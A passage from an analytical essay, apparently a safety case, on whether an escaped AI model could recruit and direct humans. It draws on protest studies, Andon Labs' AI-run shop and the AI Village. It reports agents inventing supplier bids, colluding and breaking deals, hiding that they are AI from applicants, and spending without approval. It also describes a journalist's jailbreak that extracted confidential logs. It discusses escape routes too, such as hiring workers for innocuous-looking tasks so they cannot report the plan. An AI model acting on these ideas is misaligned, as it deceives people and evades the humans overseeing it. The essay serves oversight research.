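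A single report also may not end a plan. Fraudsters can keep operating despite many complaints because nobody investigates most of them. But copies of one model may write in similar ways, so one reported conversation could help investigators find thousands of others. A developer who counts the need for secrecy as an obstacle should show that someone would receive reports and act on them.

### Whether separate influence adds up to joint action

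Whether someone joins a protest or a project depends partly on what they expect others to do. The Hong Kong experiments measured this dependence, which the mobilization formula leaves out.

The day before the 2016 march, Cantoni and colleagues told a random two thirds of their 1,234 students that 17% of those surveyed planned to attend. This raised the expected turnout among students who had guessed a lower figure, and their own attendance fell by 2.1 percentage points. Among students who had guessed a higher figure, expected turnout fell and attendance rose by 6.4 points. Many students may have felt that they weren't needed if enough others went, or that a large march was more likely to provoke a crackdown.

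The increase comes from very few people. Only 19 of the 361 students who had guessed too high marched, and 18 of those 19 were in the group that received the information. Cantoni and colleagues expect the opposite pattern in some other protests, such as a single uprising that will either topple a dictator or fail. In Myanmar, workers were more willing to give up their free day when they heard that a leader would invite nearly everyone in their group.

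These results suggest that the same message about turnout could encourage some people to march and discourage others. A model that talks to people separately could tell each person whatever was most likely to get them to march, which a speaker in front of a crowd can't do. But people who march together tend to talk, and the approach would work only until they compared what the model had told them.

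The second experiment tested whether people keep attending marches. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021) offered some of 849 students HK$350 to help estimate the size of the crowd at the 2017 march, which required them to attend. The offer raised attendance by about 10 percentage points. The effect was about the same however many of a student's classmates had received the offer, so people can be brought to a single event one at a time.

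A year later, when there was no payment, the effect depended heavily on how many classmates had also received the original offer. In study groups where three quarters of the students had received it, those students were still about 8 percentage points more likely to march than the rest of their group. Where half had received it, the difference was about 3 points. Students who were the only ones in their group to receive it were no more likely to march than their classmates, and possibly less.

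Bursztyn and colleagues think new friendships explain much of this. Students who had received the offer along with many classmates reported more new or closer friendships with politically active people. They were also the most likely to attend when they planned to, and more than 40% of those who planned to march in 2018 did so. Noam Yuchtman, one of the researchers, told the American Economic Association that organizers build lasting commitment through social groups, and that social media might help hold those groups together.

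At most about 20 students were approached alone, so the evidence about them is thin. The students also went to the first march for money, and a model's arguments might work differently. Still, the result fits what McAdam found about personal ties in Freedom Summer. It suggests that 105 people recruited separately would be a much weaker group than 105 people who knew each other, even if all of them turned up on the first day.

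If the model recruited whole clubs or introduced followers to one another, it would gain more commitment but lose some control, because followers who know each other can discover inconsistent promises, choose their own leader or decide together to stop.

### Keeping the copies consistent

Each copy of a model works from the text it is given, which doesn't automatically include what the other copies have said. A group of copies therefore needs shared records to act as one leader. Otherwise, one copy could promise a volunteer a job that another copy had already given to someone else.

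Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how badly agents' written records can work in the AI Village, a project in which 27 AI agents pursue common goals using a group chat, shared documents and memory files. The agents periodically summarize their work, and the summaries preserve conclusions but often drop the doubts attached to them. The agents also write guides that later agents never open, and those later agents learn the same lessons again.

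False records can also spread through the whole group. In one project, the agents offered charities a tool for checking who was entitled to benefits, and one of them, Heifer International, politely declined. The agents recorded this as evidence that the tool was useful. By the end, they were telling other organizations that Heifer was using it to check more than 100 million people. A message distorted by a human lieutenant usually affects only the people below that lieutenant, while an error in a memory that every copy of an AI leader reads could reach all the followers at once.

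This probably makes current agents worse leaders than their individual conversations suggest. But basing a long-lasting safety case on this weakness would be unwise. The Village combines models from different companies, whereas copies of one model would at least share the same habits. Firms already use ordinary customer databases to record what they have promised to millions of people, and a model could use one too. Kozobarich expects better models to fix some of the failures, though not agents' tendency to treat agreement among themselves as proof.

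### When software already directs millions

Ride and delivery platforms show that software can have a very large span of control. Their systems assign jobs to millions of drivers and couriers, set the pay, and track the results. Some, like the one Li and Bitterly studied, can also dismiss people. None of this requires much persuasion, and workers may follow the instructions while disliking the system.

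Courier work suits a very large span of control. Each delivery is a separate task, so couriers rarely need to coordinate with each other, and most of the relationships Graicunas counted don't arise. Couriers already know how to ride a bicycle and find an address, so in Garicano's terms they solve nearly all their problems themselves and leave few for the support office.

But these platforms depend on wages, contracts, bank accounts and legally recognised companies. If the pay stopped, most couriers would stop working the same day. The platforms are therefore good evidence that software can direct a workforce that someone has already assembled and paid for, but weak evidence that a model with nothing to offer could assemble one.

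A model with stolen or earned money could post small paid jobs without telling anyone what they were for. The workers wouldn't need to be loyal to the plan, and they would have little to report if each job looked ordinary. This could get round both the low rate at which people agree to help and the difficulty of keeping the plan secret, provided that the plan divides into tasks that untrained strangers can do separately. Work that requires experts to cooperate for months is harder to divide, and skilled people are more likely to ask what they are working on.

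### A weak leader with great reach

Suppose a good human organizer talks to 1,000 people, persuades 20% of them to help, and gets half of those to turn up. That makes 100 participants, slightly fewer than the 105 the model got from 100,000 conversations. By this count, the model made up for a success rate about 100 times lower by talking to 100 times as many people.

The two groups may be about equally useful if the task is to have 100 people each sign a petition, send a letter or turn up once. If the members must work together for half a year, the organizer's group is much stronger, because its members are more likely to know each other and have someone to settle their quarrels. The organizer has also approached far fewer people, so a plan is far more likely to stay secret. A developer can therefore defend premise 5 more easily for plans that need a lasting, secret and skilled organization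 than for plans that need many small, separate acts.

The comparison leaves out one way that wide reach could make up for weak leadership. If two or three of the 105 volunteers are good organizers, the model could put them in charge, and each might recruit another 100 people. But the model would then depend on human intermediaries again, and they could change the plan or leave with their followers.

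## What AI agents running businesses have shown

Much of the evidence about AI agents managing paid human staff comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that gives AI agents businesses to run and records what happens. Its founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, began with a simulated vending machine in 2025. By spring 2026 their agents were running a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, both with human employees.

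### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether a language model could keep a simple business running for a long time. Each task, such as ordering stock or setting a price, is easy, but the models' performance often deteriorated over long runs.

The second version of the test lasts a simulated year. It adds hostile suppliers, late or missing deliveries, and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A model's score is the money it has at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

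AI models' scores at running a vending machine business have risen quickly. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives year-end balances of $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 later averaged a record $11,182. That figure isn't strictly comparable with the others, because Opus 5 was competing with two other models for customers. Newer models haven't always done better. According to a post that Backlist reproduces, Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7, and one of its weaknesses was dealing with hostile agents.

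Opus 5 set its record partly by cheating. It invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Its rivals were not much more reliable. The agents could email each other under pseudonyms, and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol suggesting a minimum price and soon selling below it. Opus 5 still finished first, but a leader who broke promises this freely would probably lose volunteers.

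The simulated business has no staff to manage, so a high balance is mainly evidence of skill in buying, pricing and bargaining. *AutoVend* (2026) lists five newer tests set in online shops or a supermarket, which also judge an agent mainly by the business's financial results. These tests bear only indirectly on premise 5, the claim that a model could not get people to do the work for it. They are relevant because a model that can look after money can keep paying people.

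### Project Vend

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let an agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, manage a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius had to keep it stocked, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. It lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. At one point it also claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

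Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius also got a web browser, software for tracking customers and orders, and an inventory that showed what each item had cost. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare, but it was still small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports a little over $14,000 in total sales across all seven of its vending machines.

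Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. This was the closest Project Vend came to testing leadership, although the follower was another AI. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour approved about eight requests for leniency towards customers for every one it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence".

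Anthropic suspects that the business started making money in spite of Seymour, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. A simple instruction from Anthropic, to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer, helped Claudius more than Seymour did. This fits the experiments in which AI teams did no better, or slightly worse, under a more active AI manager.

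People could still talk the agents into bad decisions. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were keen until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When the staff voted on a name for the new chief executive, one person convinced Claudius, without evidence, that an entire part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". At the end of the vote, Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir was the real chief executive, and the project's supervisors had to restore Seymour.

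The *Wall Street Journal* let an agent run a vending machine in its newsroom, with a second agent as chief executive. Futurism reports that the vending agent started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and was soon ruined. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the journalists had talked it into a sort of socialist revolution in which it gave its stock away.

Anthropic thinks many of these problems arise because models are trained to be helpful, so they do business like a friend who wants to be nice. This is a serious fault in a leader, because any follower who argues confidently can change the plan. But few human managers face customers who spend months trying to trick them for fun, so Project Vend probably makes the agents look more gullible than they would be in an ordinary shop.

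Claudius also tried to hire an employee who had reported shoplifting as its security officer, offering $10 an hour. It backed down when a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to employ people and that the offer was below California's minimum wage.

### A shop with human employees

By April 2026 Andon Labs had decided that running vending machines was too easy for the best models, according to its launch post, quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district and put an agent called Luna, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, in charge of it. Luna had $100,000, a company credit card, internet access and an instruction to make a profit.

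Luna made most of the decisions itself. It designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. The shop, Andon Market, sells books, candles, prints and games. Luna monitors it through security cameras and communicates by email, phone and Slack.

Luna has been erratic as a buyer and planner. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that Luna ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 spares on sale. It tried to hire a painter based in Afghanistan, apparently because it had trouble with an alphabetical menu of locations. It could not draw its own logo the same way twice, and it invented a tea supplier.

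The shop's finances have been poor too. Thirteen days after the opening, a blog post in Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, described growing revenue, deals with local artists and a new book club. Luna also predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By August the shop still had no profit, and Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* put the remaining balance at $61,200. Some of the missing $38,800 presumably paid for opening the shop, so the monthly losses may be smaller than the drop in the balance suggests. But Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a visit in September when the shop had no customers.

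Petersson blames both lenient management and weak business sense. With only one shop, we can't tell how much each contributed, or how much was due to the location. No one gave a human manager the same money and a similar lease, so we don't know what an ordinary manager would have lost. That comparison would need several managers, since store managers differ widely in skill.

Luna also depended on human support, meaning the money, legal standing, physical work and contacts that people give an agent during a test. The last column of the table lists what a model without a cooperative owner might need instead.

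| Support | What people did for Luna | What a model without an owner would need |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Andon Labs provided $100,000 and a credit card | Earned or stolen money |
| Premises | Andon Labs signed the lease | A person or company willing to sign |
| Employment | Andon Labs employed the staff and guaranteed their pay | A front company, or informal paid jobs |
| Physical work | Employees served customers and filled shelves | Workers it could recruit and pay itself |
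| Supervision | Andon Labs reminded Luna of its own rules and reviewed its decision to dismiss someone | Better memory software, or a human deputy |

Most of what we know about the shop comes from Andon Labs, which benefits from the attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market the startup. The company has been open about Luna's failures, but these are also good publicity for a business that tests AI agents.

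### Luna as a shop manager

An ordinary shop manager recruits staff, tells them what to do, draws up the rota, corrects poor work and tries to keep good staff. Luna was much better at recruiting than at the other tasks.

Luna began recruiting almost at once. Within five minutes it had created profiles on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist and written a job description, and more than 100 people applied, according to Claw Times. Luna interviewed about 20 of them in calls with its camera off. It offered some of them a job after one call of 5 to 15 minutes, and it rejected computer science students who had applied out of curiosity but had never worked in a shop. It initially hired two full-time workers.

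A human manager could hardly have been faster. It is harder to judge whether a human would have chosen better people, because nobody asked experienced managers to choose from the same applicants. Luna had hired three people by August, and one was a bad hire, but any manager could make one bad hire in three.

Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It said that mentioning this in the advertisement would confuse people and put off good candidates. Li and Bitterly found that workers trust AI managers less, so Luna may have been right. The 100 applications are therefore evidence of how many people answer an ordinary job advertisement, and far fewer might knowingly apply to an AI. Still, at least one of the first two employees, Felix Johnson, took the job knowing that an AI had chosen him. He told Moneywise that he had been wary of AI scams but came out of the interview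 impressed and "a little jarred".

Like Luna, the lead agent at Andon Labs' café succeeded at hiring. Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, the agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by telephone and made offers, all without human help.

Giving instructions went less well. Customers at Andon Market order by picking up a telephone and talking to Luna. When two doctors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy mugs in June, Luna was offline. Nobody had authorised the employee on duty to accept cash, a card or an online payment, which an ordinary manager would have done. The doctors then spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, and the mugs arrived broken.

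Luna's staff seem to have had little direction. One employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that the job was the easiest he'd ever had and called his boss "a damn near non-entity". He was more worried about Luna's failure to make money than about being fired.

An AI agent called Mona manages the café in Stockholm, but the staff ended up instructing it. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona ordering 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, until they warned that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and named it the "Hall of Shame". These are buying mistakes, but a manager whose staff display its mistakes to customers may find it harder to get them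 to follow an unwelcome order.

Luna failed to manage the staff rota in the shop's first week or so, a task that should be easy for a computer. Accounts differ. SFist (2026) reports that Luna forgot to schedule anyone for opening day. The Next Web places the mistake a day later, when Luna lost the rota and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in. The JOAI describes three days with nobody scheduled, followed by an apology. A nervous new manager might make the same mistake once. An ordinary calendar program with an alert for empty shifts would probably have prevented it, so a developer should not treat it as evidence of a lasting weakness.

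The best-documented failure concerns discipline. Luna had written an employee handbook that called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and possible dismissal for further lateness. One employee then came late to 17 of 23 shifts. If the lateness was spread evenly, the third late arrival came on about the fourth shift.

Luna recorded only 6 of the 17, according to TechFeed. The employee also opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone, bought snacks on the company card and left the shop floor without permission. Luna had issued some warnings and arranged extra training, but it had lost track of the handbook and took no further action.

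In August 2026 Andon Labs intervened. It told Luna to search its memory for the rules. It then told Luna to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit", according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Luna first recommended a formal warning. It recommended dismissal only after an Andon Labs staff member mentioned the previous warnings and prompted it again, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally... misanthropic*. Luna suggested that a person break the news, so Andon Labs staff reviewed the decision and carried it out.

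Andon Labs believes this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human. The firing is weak evidence that Luna could have made the decision alone, because asking whether someone is really the right fit comes close to suggesting the answer. Petersson said a human manager would have acted much earlier. That is an opinion and not a measured comparison, but few shop managers would be likely to ignore 11 late arrivals.

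Andon Labs replayed the case with other models. The most advanced ones reached the same decision as Luna, while weaker ones were more hesitant. Reports differ on which model Luna was using by then. The Next Web names Sonnet 4.6, the model Luna started on, but The Star and TechFeed name Opus 4.8. If The Star and TechFeed are right, the bad rota and the late dismissal were failures of two different models.

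Luna's leniency would be a poor basis for premise 5. A single reminder was enough for it to find the handbook, and software could send one every week. Leniency may also come from training that developers can change. Petersson warned that developers are increasingly training models to be ruthless in pursuit of goals, and Opus 5's behaviour in the vending simulation gives his warning some support.

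On staff retention, the employee who spoke to Pirate Wires had been at the shop since it opened. In September, Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* described the employees as satisfied despite the losses. With only three hires, a turnover rate would mean very little. People's reasons for staying also reflect less well on Luna than the fact that they stayed. One worker quoted in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект вперше звільнив людину* (2026) found the arrangement sickening but needed a job. Retention also involves keeping people working towards the goal, which is harder than keeping them employed, and a manager who lets people arrive late may keep them for years without achieving that.

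### Wages and mobilization

Luna's employees had good reason to come to work whatever they thought of Luna, because Andon Labs guaranteed their pay and the law protected them as in any other job. Selling candles also carries no risk and requires no belief in a cause. The shop is therefore a weak test of mobilization, since we can't tell from it whether anyone would have followed Luna without pay.

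We don't know how much Luna's leadership added to the effect of the wages. To find out, Andon Labs could open several small shops and have Luna manage half of them, while the staff in the other half get the same pay and a written list of tasks but no manager. If the staff without a manager were as punctual and sold as much, Luna's leader effect would be close to zero. The employee who called Luna a near non-entity might expect that result.

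The book club could be better evidence of Luna's leadership ability than the payroll, since its members come without pay. Attendance over several months, especially after the novelty of an AI host wore off, would be a modest measure of whether Luna can keep a group together.

Yet paid work is also a realistic way for a model with money to get help. Most strangers would ignore a message from a model asking for unpaid help, but advertising a job brings people to the model. More than 100 people approached Luna after it posted some free or cheap job advertisements.

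A rough budget gives the number of workers a model could afford:

*people hired = money / (hourly pay × hours each)*

At $25 an hour, an eight-hour day costs $200 per person. Hiring 105 people for a day, the number that 100,000 conversations produced in the earlier example, would cost $21,000, about a fifth of Luna's starting money. Taxes and fees would raise the cost, and some people would not turn up. Even so, an agent that can pay people needs much less persuasion to get a single day's lawful work from them.

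The $100,000 would run out quickly on longer projects. Two full-time workers at the same rate cost $2,000 a week, so they would use it up in 50 weeks even if the shop had no other expenses. Opus 5's record balance of $11,182, if it were real money, would pay one such worker for about 11 weeks. Andon Market has spent far more than it has earned. On this record, running a small business would be a poor way for an escaped model to pay for a workforce. The model would probably do better by stealing the money or finding a rich sympathizer.

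Johnson's worry about scams also suggests that shop workers may be suspicious of an employer they can't meet. An escaped model would not have a company like Andon Labs to reassure them.

A model that an owner has already put in charge of a business starts with none of these difficulties, and its staff are used to taking its instructions. It could add a harmful errand to an ordinary day's work without recruiting anyone, and Luna's weaknesses as a manager might then matter very little. A developer defending premise 5 for such a model would need evidence that employees notice odd instructions and report them to a human. The Stockholm baristas noticed 120 eggs, but an errand that looked like normal business would be much harder to spot.

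## What AI agents have shown when recruiting volunteers and donors

The AI Village, the public experiment whose unreliable agent records Kozobarich described, is a better test than Andon Market of whether people will help an AI without pay. Its agents get a new goal most weeks, and several goals have required them to get unpaid strangers to donate money, come to an event or pick up litter.

### How the Village works

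AI Digest, a website of articles and demonstrations about AI, has run the AI Village every weekday since April 2025. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes each agent as an ordinary language model with its own computer, email account and internet access. The model receives a screenshot, chooses an action such as a click or a message to the other agents, and receives a new screenshot. It can read only a limited amount of text at once, so about every 40 actions it writes notes for itself and starts again from them. Agents have permanently stopped tweeting because their notes no longer mentioned a Twitter account.

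Staff set each goal and then usually send one to four messages a week. Until August 2025, anyone watching could also write in the agents' group chat. Visitors helped agents when they got stuck using their computers, but also sent them on pointless errands and sometimes tricked them. Staff closed the chat to visitors once newer models no longer needed the help. By April 2026, they had also made agents ask for approval before contacting people who hadn't written to them first. Staff approve a message only if it would be of substantial value to the recipient.

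Binksmith also tested whether the Village's software limits what the models can do. For four months, a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 worked in the Village using software based on Anthropic's coding tool, and the staff noticed no major difference between the two copies. This informal comparison is some evidence that the Village's usual software wasn't limiting the model. But Binksmith expects software built for a particular task to do better, so the same models might perform better with software designed for organizing volunteers.

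Models write many of the Village's public summaries, which carry a warning that they may contain errors. The summaries seem roughly reliable about numbers. For one event, the summary gives a turnout of about 25, while the staff's blog gives 23.

### The 2025 charity drive

The Village's first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money as possible for it. The team began with OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the staff later replaced all but Claude 3.7 Sonnet with newer models. According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, the agents worked for about two hours a day for 30 days. They raised $1,984, of which $1,481 went to Helen Keller International and $503 to the Malaria Consortium. The team's own target was $7,000, according to an agent's notes reproduced by AI Digest.

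Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It set up the donation page, ran a Twitter account, sent a press release and answered questions from the public. Reddit suspended o1 for being a bot, and GPT-4o kept pausing itself for reasons the staff never discovered. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet made basic mistakes, such as making up the email address when it decided to thank the donors.

We can't tell how much of the money came in because of this work. *AI agents raised $2,000 for EA charities* notes that the agents' post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people interested in effective charity, had no upvotes at the end of the drive, and suggests that some people may have donated out of pity. Tekofsky (2026) later wrote in *More capable AI, less money raised* that most of the donations had come from people who were watching the agents. The agents therefore raised money mainly from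 an audience that the experiment had attracted, and an escaped model would not have that audience.

### A story in the park

The agents then chose to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes a team of o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, which Claude Opus 4 joined later. They again worked for two hours a day, and AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025) says the effort took 33 days.

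o3 was responsible for finding a venue and invented a budget for it. In 26 days the agents sent a total of eight emails to venues, and the one that negotiated with them wanted $7,500. The staff eventually told them to stop looking and pick a public park. o3 also invented a mailing list of 93 people. The other agents copied the claim into their notes, and all of them spent four days searching for the file while people in the chat told them that it had never existed.

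Two days before the event, the agents thought nobody had signed up, until Claude Opus 4 checked the form and found eight names. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had tweeted a request for someone to run the event on the day, and Larissa Schiavo volunteered. On 18 June 2025, twenty-three people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco. Schiavo read out the story, and the audience voted on what should happen next. Claude Opus 4 corrected the story during the performance.

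A turnout of 23 is well short of 100, but weak models still managed to bring a group of strangers together. They had a lot of human support. Visitors taught them to paste links properly and told them when the sign-up form was broken, and the staff provided someone to film the event. Some of the success was luck. While Claude Opus 4 was trying to order cheese pizza for the guests, a running group nearby offered the guests its leftover cheese pizza. Someone reading only the agents' messages would probably have credited the model with the delivery.

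### Studies, emails and a dirty park

In September 2025 the staff asked the agents to run an experiment on human subjects. According to AI Digest, the agents needed 126 responses and got 39, then discovered they had forgotten to include the difference between groups that they meant to study. In October they emailed more than 50 charities and similar organizations about the benefits tool that Heifer International declined. AI Digest's summary omits that refusal and gives no count of replies.

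The agents had more success with physical work. In February 2026 the team, which now included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, had five days, at four hours a day, to adopt a park and get it cleaned. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* describes how they used public complaint records to choose Devoe Park in the Bronx, which had 260 litter complaints, and Mission Dolores Park in San Francisco.

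Choosing a park this way is good planning that few volunteers would bother to do. Much of the agents' later work was worse than a beginner's. They struggled for hours to make a sign-up form, and nobody answered their formal requests for human helpers. On the fourth day, Gemini 3 Pro noticed that their documents gave the wrong address for Devoe Park, which would have sent volunteers to another park three miles away. San Francisco's parks department wanted three to four weeks' notice, so the agents postponed that clean-up.

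Thirteen people signed up, ten of them for Devoe Park. One San Francisco volunteer said the agents' article on why parks stay dirty had attracted them. But the agents owed much of their progress to Alice, a volunteer who found the project online. She publicized it on Tumblr and organized a group of four for the clean-up. She also cleaned a park in Philadelphia on her own initiative and sent the agents photographs. If her group is among the ten sign-ups for Devoe Park, she recruited a large share of them.

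Thirteen people had promised to come to the clean-up, but the summary ends on the Friday before it and so doesn't include how many came. The event presumably went ahead, because the agents later published a toolkit for organizing clean-ups based on their "real experience" at Devoe Park.

Alice's role could support either side of the argument about premise 5, the mobilization premise. The agents needed her because they were bad at organizing people themselves. But they recruited her at no cost, with a public appeal and some articles, so a model may not need to be good at organizing people if it can attract one person who is.

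### Why better models raised less money

In April 2026 the agents raised money again, this time for Doctors Without Borders. The main team was Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 joining near the end. Tekofsky reports that they had about as many hours as the 2025 team. *We Hit $205 Raised*, a post from the campaign, gives a target of $5,000. According to AI Digest, they raised $510 from 17 donors, an average of $30 each. That total is about a quarter of what the 2025 team raised.

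The models were much more capable than the previous year's and produced far more. They made a 29-page website, two videos, two games, and a poem that the site would reveal when donations reached $500. For weeks they had treated $232, the amount on one of the 2025 donation pages, as all they needed to beat.

Tekofsky's main explanation is that fewer people were watching. AI agents had become common at work, so a fundraiser run by them was less of a novelty. This made the task harder, but it doesn't reflect the models' ability. A human fundraiser whose pitch was no longer new would have had the same problem.

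Closing the chat also changed the test. Donors could no longer talk to the agents and watch them respond, which had been part of the fun. The agents also lost the visitors who used to correct their mistakes. The 2025 agents had that help, so their total probably overstates what those models could have raised alone. Even with the chat closed, the agents got some help. A supporter called Minuteandone told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed was impossible, and suggested making a game. Minuteandone also objected that the site's thank-you letters felt like lying, because the agents hadn't written them.

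Promoting the campaign to other AIs was more clearly a failure of ability. The agents did much of their advertising on social networks for AI agents, whose members have little or no money to give. A competent fundraiser would ask early on who the donors would be. On one of these networks, a blogging site with 37 writers, Claude Opus posted 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. The agents turned to people after criticism, but GPT-5.4 had barely ten followers on Twitter, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet had gained hundreds there in 2025.

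Even this failure was partly due to the test. The agents had just spent a week interacting with AIs outside the Village. They also needed approval to contact people but not other AIs, so the rules made it easier to reach the audience that was no use to them. One of the agents, gemini-3-1-pro (2026), calls the ban on unsolicited messages a strict rule in its appeal *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*. A bug in the approval tool lost all the requests from one day, and later approvals were slow.

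An escaped model would ignore such a rule, so the 2026 result may understate what the same models could raise without it. However, Binksmith explains that the staff introduced the rule because agents often overestimated how much people would value their messages, or didn't consider this at all. Without it, the agents might mostly have annoyed people. The rule also prevented agents from influencing many people one-to-one in parallel, and neither drive tested what happens when thousands of copies each ask a different person for $30.

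The fall from $1,984 to $510 is therefore not evidence that newer models are worse at raising money, and Tekofsky rejects that conclusion too. But it shows that building websites and videos quickly isn't enough to bring in donors. The staff could have measured the change in ability by running a team of 2025 models at the same time under the same rules, with a separate donation page.

### Seventy sign-ups and fifteen guests

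On Monday 8 June 2026 the staff gave four agents until Saturday to organize a public event in San Francisco. The four were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6. Claude Fable 5 joined on the second day but missed the event because Anthropic had suspended access to the model in response to a US export control directive. AI Digest (2026) describes this in a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

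This time the staff assigned Schiavo, by then an experienced event organizer, to help from the start. She offered the agents two venues and signed the rental agreement for the one they chose, which holds about 150 people. She also did the shopping and printing, tested the equipment, and hosted the evening. The agents planned the programme, built games for the guests, and wrote the signs and instructions. Claude Fable 5 went through the materials as an imaginary shy guest and found several places where one would get stuck.

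Schiavo and the agents directed each other. On the night of the show, she asked them to put instructions for running it at the top of her to-do list, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so. Earlier in the week, she had made them reduce their sprawling plans to one document and reverse a decision not to print QR codes. Still, a skilled person was carrying out a plan that AI agents had largely written, which is better evidence of leadership ability than the sign-up numbers are. But she had agreed to help the agents before they had done anything to earn it.

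More than 70 people said they would come, and 15 did. The follow-through rate, one of the three terms in the mobilization formula, was therefore:

*follow-through rate = 15 / 70 ≈ 21%*

At this rate, the agents would need about 470 sign-ups to get 100 people into a room. The true turnout rate may be somewhat lower, because there were more than 70 sign-ups and the 15 attendees may include friends of Schiavo's who had come to help. Even if both numbers are exact, chance alone means the long-run rate for events like this could plausibly be from 13% to 32%.

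Another weakness of this measure is that sign-ups are informative only if most people who intend to come use the form. Two days before the 2025 event, eight people had signed up, and 23 came, which would be a follow-through rate of almost 300%.

The 21% is close to the rate among the Hong Kong students who planned to march and far below the rate among the Freedom Summer applicants, even though going to a free party is much easier than either. This is only weak evidence that the agents did badly. Signing up for a free party takes a few seconds, and people who do so often have little intention of going, whereas the volunteers for Mississippi had filled in a serious application. The Village's newsletter had also brought in a good part of the sign-ups, probably including many people who were curious about AI but had no tie to the agents or to each other.

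The staff could have measured how much the agents contributed by having them send personal reminders to a random half of the people who signed up, then comparing attendance in the two halves. If Schiavo had sent reminders to another group, the same event would also have provided a human baseline.

The agents were slow once the guests arrived. Claude Opus 4.8 took 69 seconds to respond to its first cue because it was writing notes to itself, and Kimi K2.6 went silent twice. When a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, one agent called it a utility knife, another called it cloth or a strap, and a third called it a white rectangle. Schiavo led the evening, since an organizer that can't see the room or react within a minute needs someone else to lead.

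### A meetup in Manchester

Other people have tried the same thing with less supervision. On 1 April 2026 a hotel in Manchester hosted a free evening of talks for users of OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. The event's website, OpenClaw Manchester (2026), attributes the organizing "entirely" to an agent called Gaskell, but Semafor's *How I jailbroke an AI agent*, published before the event, describes a team of seven agents with three human overseers.

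Khubair Nazir, a 19-year-old student, set up the project. One of the agents ordered £1,426 of catering without approval, so it lost its access to email. Gaskell offered a Semafor journalist an exclusive story that it had already offered to others. When the journalist asked which reporters it had contacted, it refused to answer, saying this was confidential. When the journalist then asked for its raw logs, it supplied the reporters' names and some of their emails.

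The team had apparently found a venue and at least one speaker, so agents and a few human helpers could arrange the parts of a small event. The leaked logs matter more for plans that require secrecy, because an organizer that reveals everyone's names when a stranger rephrases the question could not run a conspiracy for long. Nazir also found that the agents didn't distinguish between public and private conversations. But this was one student's experiment, and a developer could presumably train a model not to reveal its logs.

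### Compared with a local volunteer organizer

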